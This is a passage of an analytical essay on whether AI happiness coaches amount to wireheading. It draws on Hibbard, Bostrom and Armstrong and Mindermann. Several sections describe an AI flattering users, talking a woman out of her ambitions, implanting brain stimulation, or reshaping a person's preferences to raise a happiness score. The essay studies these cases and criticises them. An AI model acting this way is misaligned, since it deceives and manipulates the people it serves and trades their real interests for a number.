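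Happiness is informed if it doesn't depend on false beliefs about parts of life that matter to the person. Sumner's critics and supporters discuss a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner stole from the company. Happiness is autonomous if the person's standards don't come from coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. A beggar may say he is satisfied because he has learned to expect nothing. He isn't wrong about the facts, but he never had a chance to form his own standards.

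Sumner leaves the final judgment to the person. If the businessman learned the truth, he could decide that his life had been a farce, or that it had been great anyway. This respects his opinion, but if he dies without learning the truth, he never gets the chance to decide.

Petersen's main counterexample is a robber who points a gun at you and counts to ten. You have never felt worse. The gun is a toy, and at ten he walks away. Your terror depended on a false belief, so by Sumner's conditions it did not make your life go worse at the time, which is hard to accept. A defender could apply the conditions only to happiness and say that fear is bad whatever causes it, but would then have to explain why pleasure is different.

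Petersen also imagines that the businessman would prefer not to know, because he doesn't want to risk his happiness. Petersen thinks more people would then accept that his life was going well. That seems right, and it may help Sumner, since the businessman has at least chosen his ignorance, unlike the man whose chatbot told him he was right about his sister.

The autonomy condition has another problem, because people can lower their standards without anyone oppressing them. Some are undemanding by temperament, and others get used to a disappointing life. An AI coach that listens patiently every evening could teach a person to hope for less without coercing them.

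### The case for engineered happiness

For a hedonist, the trouble with wireheading is practical. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, makes this case for the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness. The essay describes three ways in which wireheading goes wrong:

- Drugs stop working. Each dose gives less pleasure, and when people stop they feel worse than before.
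- Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but some people press the button so often that they neglect food, sleep and their children. (People who already feel fine can usually leave it alone.)
- Blissful people who contribute nothing may lose out to "pure replicators", beings who don't care how anyone feels and put all their effort into surviving and multiplying.

Gómez-Emilsson's solution is to redesign the brain so that enjoying one kind of happiness makes that kind temporarily weaker and another kind easier to reach. Two imaginary people, Leona and Link, are full of energy in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They always feel wonderful but never get stuck in one state. Gómez-Emilsson also requires that such people have an accurate enough picture of the world, keep learning, resist mind control, and be able to leave any state.

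Hedonists can also use the reversal test, an argument from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Under this test, anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase a human trait, but not good to reduce it, should explain why the present amount is the best one. Hardly anyone thinks the world would improve if everybody were a little less happy, so people who object to making everybody a lot happier should give that explanation. But the test doesn't address Nozick's objection, which isn't about the amount of happiness. The parents who refuse a deceived life for their daughter can still want her to be much happier than they are.

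A better objection to permanent bliss is that bad feelings are useful. Someone who always feels wonderful may not notice that her marriage is failing. Gómez-Emilsson could reply, as Pearce does about genetic engineering, that people would still have better and worse days, so a fall from ecstatic to cheerful could warn her that something was wrong. But the warning would only help if the fall bothered her enough to do something about it.

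Several of the essay's conditions are also weakly justified. Gómez-Emilsson wants people to have an accurate picture of the world because they need one to survive and compete. If an AI did all the work and kept everyone safe, that reason would disappear, and a pleasant delusion would do no harm by a hedonist's standards. Those who would still want the accurate picture agree with Nozick that pleasant experience is not all that matters.

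### Training a machine on smiles

Leona and Link at least chose their own happiness, but an AI given the job of making people happy might change them without asking.

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed making powerful AI safe by giving it love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines and use it to reward them, so that they learned to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard saw that this could go wrong if the reward were a single number such as average happiness. If three people have scores of 2, 6 and 7, the average is 5, and killing the unhappiest person raises it to 6.5. He wanted the machines to care about each person, as a mother cares about each of her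 children.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, an example he repeated in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, since a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard was right that it could, but Yudkowsky had also made an objection that doesn't depend on the machine confusing the two. Hibbard's *Re* (2003), a message to a mailing list, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a euphoric drug would satisfy the goal too, and that the design "will appear to work" while the AI lacks the power to do anything more drastic.

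Hibbard found a similar error himself. By 2008 he had replaced expressions of happiness with "long-term life satisfaction" as the AI's goal. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admits that an AI with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This matters for happiness exercises because life satisfaction is the measure psychologists have settled on most firmly. It also matters for chatbots because, after an update that made its chatbot flatter users, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

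Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its designers would hate. IEET, a technology ethics institute, published a commentary that goes through his examples. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyze their faces in a grin. If the designers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it could put electrodes in their pleasure centers. The AI may understand that nobody meant this but do it anyway, because following the designers' intentions isn't part of its goal.

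Part of Bostrom's argument is out of date. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it. Today's chatbots have learned the ordinary meaning of the word from text and can explain what is wrong with a paralyzed smile. But training on users' ratings still favors whatever raises the ratings, however well the model can explain happiness. The IEET commentary mentions another objection, that Bostrom assumes a style of AI that designers don't have to build. That's true, and nobody has to build a happiness coach that maximizes one number. But an app that used people's mood ratings to choose their exercises would come close to doing that.

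### The same goal with stronger options

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and makes money. It pleases the sponsor more as it becomes more capable, until it finds that electrodes would make the sponsor happier.

The same thing can happen with a happiness coach. Suppose an AI always picks the available method that raises a woman's happiness score the most, measured in standard deviations. The figure for the gratitude list is the average effect that Choi and colleagues found for gratitude exercises. The other three figures are invented.

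| Method | Rise in score | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a gratitude list | +0.19 | A way to send her messages |
| Flatter her | +0.3 (invented) | Long conversations with her |
| Talk her out of her ambitions | +0.6 (invented) | Her trust, and a good idea of what persuades her |
| Stimulate her brain directly | +3 (invented) | Control of an implant |

The first version of the AI can only send messages, so it suggests the list, and anyone watching would call it a coach. The second can hold long conversations, so it flatters her.

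The third version talks her out of her ambitions. She can come to agree with Diener's statement "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" because her life gets better or because she lowers her ideal. Suppose she works in a shop and wants to make films. She might need ten years to become a filmmaker, and she might fail, whereas a few months of gentle conversation might be enough for her to give up the idea.

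The fourth version uses the implant. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 3 standard deviations would make the average user happier than about 99.9% of people without an implant. With a standard deviation of six points, that is a rise of 18 points on Diener's scale. The questionnaire couldn't record all of it, because someone who starts at 24 out of 35 can gain only 11. But 11 points is 1.8 standard deviations, three times the rise the AI gets by talking her out of making films, so it would still choose the implant.

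All four versions have the same goal. The first behaved like a coach only because it had no stronger method. A company that looked only at the scores would see steady progress and might take the first version's good behavior as evidence that the goal was safe.

The company could subtract a penalty for methods it dislikes. For the gratitude list to score highest, the penalty would have to be more than 0.11 for flattery, 0.41 for talking her out of her ambitions and 2.81 for the implant. This works only if the company thinks of every bad method and can detect it. If it penalizes flattery and implants but forgets about ambitions, the AI will talk her out of making films.

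Real AI coaches are more complicated than this example, because companies usually combine several reward signals and their staff look at what the product does. The example shows which way a single score would push a coach, but it doesn't predict how any particular app will behave.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a better remedy, which is to judge possible futures by people's present values. The AI would simulate the woman as she is now, show the simulation what her life would be like after each method, and ask it to rate each life from 0 to 1. It might give 0.7 to the life with the gratitude list, 0.4 to the one with a flatterer, 0.2 to the one without films and 0 to the one with the implant. The AI would gain nothing by making her easier to please, because only her present self does the rating.

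However, an AI that serves a person's present values can trap her in them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) illustrates this with a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. At first the player cares only about delivering plates, but she would come to enjoy delivering onions if she tried it. Each plate needs three onions, so she could end up with a higher reward by caring about onions. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to keep her from ever delivering an onion, while one that serves her final preferences might block the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. Similarly, an AI coach could steer a student away from a philosophy class because it might change her mind about money, or push her into it for the same reason.

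Hibbard knew that people's values have to be able to change, and wanted the AI to relearn them regularly. But then somebody has to distinguish the changes a person made herself from those the AI caused.

### Serving preferences or overriding them

An AI can't make that distinction just by watching what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this with a simple model. A person has a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome to her, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions, along with all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation:

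p(R) = π

Any behavior can fit any set of wants, given the right assumption about how the person turns wants into actions. If the woman never applies to film school, she may not want to make films, or she may want to very much and be afraid of rejection. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because a person who wanted the opposite of everything she seems to want, and always acted against her own wants, would behave the same way, and that explanation is about as simple. An AI therefore needs some assumptions about what people want and how they err in pursuing it. If it talks the woman out of making films and she stops mentioning them, it could conclude that she never wanted to make them.

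Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her actions turn out badly by her own reward function. They contrast informative ads, which help people get what they want, with manipulative ones, which mildly override their preferences. The extreme cases are drug injections and forced brain surgery, which they call a form of human wireheading.

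They also show why overriding can pay even for an AI that is supposed to serve the person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's life is worth 0.5 by her real preferences if the AI leaves her alone. The AI could turn her into someone who is perfectly content to watch films at home. That life would be worth 0.45 by her real preferences but 1 by her new ones. If the AI gives even a 20% chance to the idea that the new preferences would count as truly hers, the expected value of changing her is

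0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56

This is more than 0.5, so the AI changes her, although it thinks this is probably against her wishes. The AI can act on a preference because it is easy to satisfy, even when it thinks that preference is probably the wrong one.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the definition of overriding has an odd consequence. Suppose someone wants to write every morning but keeps oversleeping. An AI that took control of her body and made her write would not be overriding her preferences, because it would raise the value of her life by her own reward function, while an AI that left her in bed would be overriding them. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

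Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, want designers to protect people's control over their own lives as a separate goal, so that an AI can't trade it away for satisfaction. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed the values of simulated people even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so this shows only that small nudges can add up. But a coach that someone talks to every evening for years would have time for many small nudges.

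### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any method of making people happier.

**Does the feeling depend on the facts?** This question comes from Nozick and from Sumner's condition about information. The woman with the notebook is pleased that her brother phoned, and would stop being pleased about it if she learned that the call was a prank. Stimulation from an electrode would feel just as good whatever her brother did.

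**Can the person see the method and stop it?** Sumner's autonomy condition and Gómez-Emilsson's requirement that people be able to leave any state both lead to this question. Seeing the method matters as well as being able to stop it, because people can close a chatbot that flatters them but have little reason to if they take the flattery for an honest opinion.

**Can discontent still prompt change?** The LessWrong writer's original worry was that journaling might prevent this. A person passes this test if a bad job still bothers her enough that she would look for another one, even if she isn't miserable.

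**Is the target the person's life or a score?** Hibbard's mistake shows why this matters. One test is whether the designers would be satisfied if the score rose and nothing else changed. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, contrasts acting on someone's muscles or brain chemistry with acting on "the bits of the world that usually make them happy". That contrast is too strict for happiness exercises, many of which change only what a person notices. Such exercises can still pass, because noticing a good lunch is part of having a good life.

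A hedonist would reject the question about facts but has practical reasons to keep the questions about stopping and discontent, since even a hedonist can choose the wrong kind of bliss. Failing a test is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that a method is wrong. A failure should count for more if the method works for years or affects a large part of someone's life.

### The cases

| Method | Answers to facts? | Can see and stop it? | Discontent can prompt change? | Life or score? |
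|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good things | Yes, the events happened | Yes | Yes, she can still complain | Life, if she wants to enjoy her days more |
| Signature strengths | Mostly, though everyone gets a top five | Yes | Yes | Life, since she acts differently |
| Gratitude list | Yes | Yes | Usually | Life |
| Thanking a powerful person who wronged you | Partly, since the wrong was real too | Yes | Often not, since people became less willing to protest | Depends on why she gives thanks |
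| Savoring walk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Life |
| US Army program | Mostly | No, it was compulsory | Doubtful | Partly scores, partly the Army's needs |
| Bristol course | Yes | Yes, it is optional | Yes | Mostly life |
| Flourish | Mostly | Partly, since users can quit but can't see how it chooses | Probably, but nobody has tested it | Both |
| Flattering chatbot | No | Hardly, since people rate it as objective | Less, since people are less willing to make amends | Score |
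| Genetically raised set points | Yes, if good days still feel better | No, if parents choose for a child | That is the intention | Depends on which genes change |

(The pie chart and the reviews of trials are about evidence, not methods, so they have no rows of their own.)

The ordinary exercises look more like coaching than wireheading. They are brief, the person understands what she is doing, and most of what she attends to is real. Their effect is also small, and a rise in happiness of 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely to keep someone from noticing that she hates her job.

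A gratitude exercise can pass or fail depending on how someone uses it. It passes when a worker lists her friends and good meals, but may fail when she writes a thank-you letter to a boss who has cheated her, as Ehrenreich warned. A coach that suggests gratitude should therefore ask whom the person wants to thank.

The Army program taught much the same skills as the Bristol course but does worse on these tests because of how the Army ran it. Soldiers couldn't refuse, and the Army had its own reasons for wanting them to cope. If the program had raised female soldiers' trust scores without reducing sexual assaults, for example, it would have failed the tests about discontent and the target, even if every good thing the soldiers wrote down was true.

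Flourish is the hardest to classify as coaching or wireheading. Its suggestion to compliment a friend is meant to improve the user's life, but its streaks and ratings reward use and approval. The company could bring it closer to coaching by showing users why it chose an exercise, and by checking its choices against something other than mood and approval, such as whether users see their friends more often.

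If genetic engineering raised a child's happiness set point, the child's feelings could still respond to facts, but the child couldn't agree to the change beforehand or stop it afterwards. This objection isn't decisive, because children don't choose their genes now either, but parents would need to be much surer of the effects than someone trying a gratitude list.

### Would the tests condemn consolation?

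These tests may seem too broad. At a funeral, friends tell the widow about the good years, leave out the drinking, and say that she did everything she could. They are trying to change how she feels, they choose their facts, and some of what they say may be false. If that counts as wireheading, calling something wireheading is no longer much of a criticism.

Most consolation passes these tests, though. The stories are true, and the widow knows why her friends are telling them. The test about discontent applies only where discontent could prompt a change, and her grief can't bring her husband back. Like a painkiller, an evening of comfort may help her sleep and deal with the bank the next day. Consolation also tends to come in the limited doses that Nozick accepted. Her friends go home, and if she still isn't eating a month later, they tell her to see a doctor. A chatbot that gave her the same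 comfort every night for years, and never mentioned a doctor, would be harder to defend.

Comforting people often means correcting a mistake. If the widow blames herself for missing a heart defect that no one could have noticed, her guilt rests on a false belief, like the fear of the toy gun. Telling her that nobody could have known makes her feel better by correcting that belief.

That leaves the kind lie. Suppose the widow did ignore her husband's chest pains, and a friend tells her that she did nothing wrong. This fails the test about facts, but it may still be the right thing to say at the funeral, because she can no longer put anything right with him. A chatbot can say the same words to the man who quarreled with his sister, but she is alive and he could still call her.
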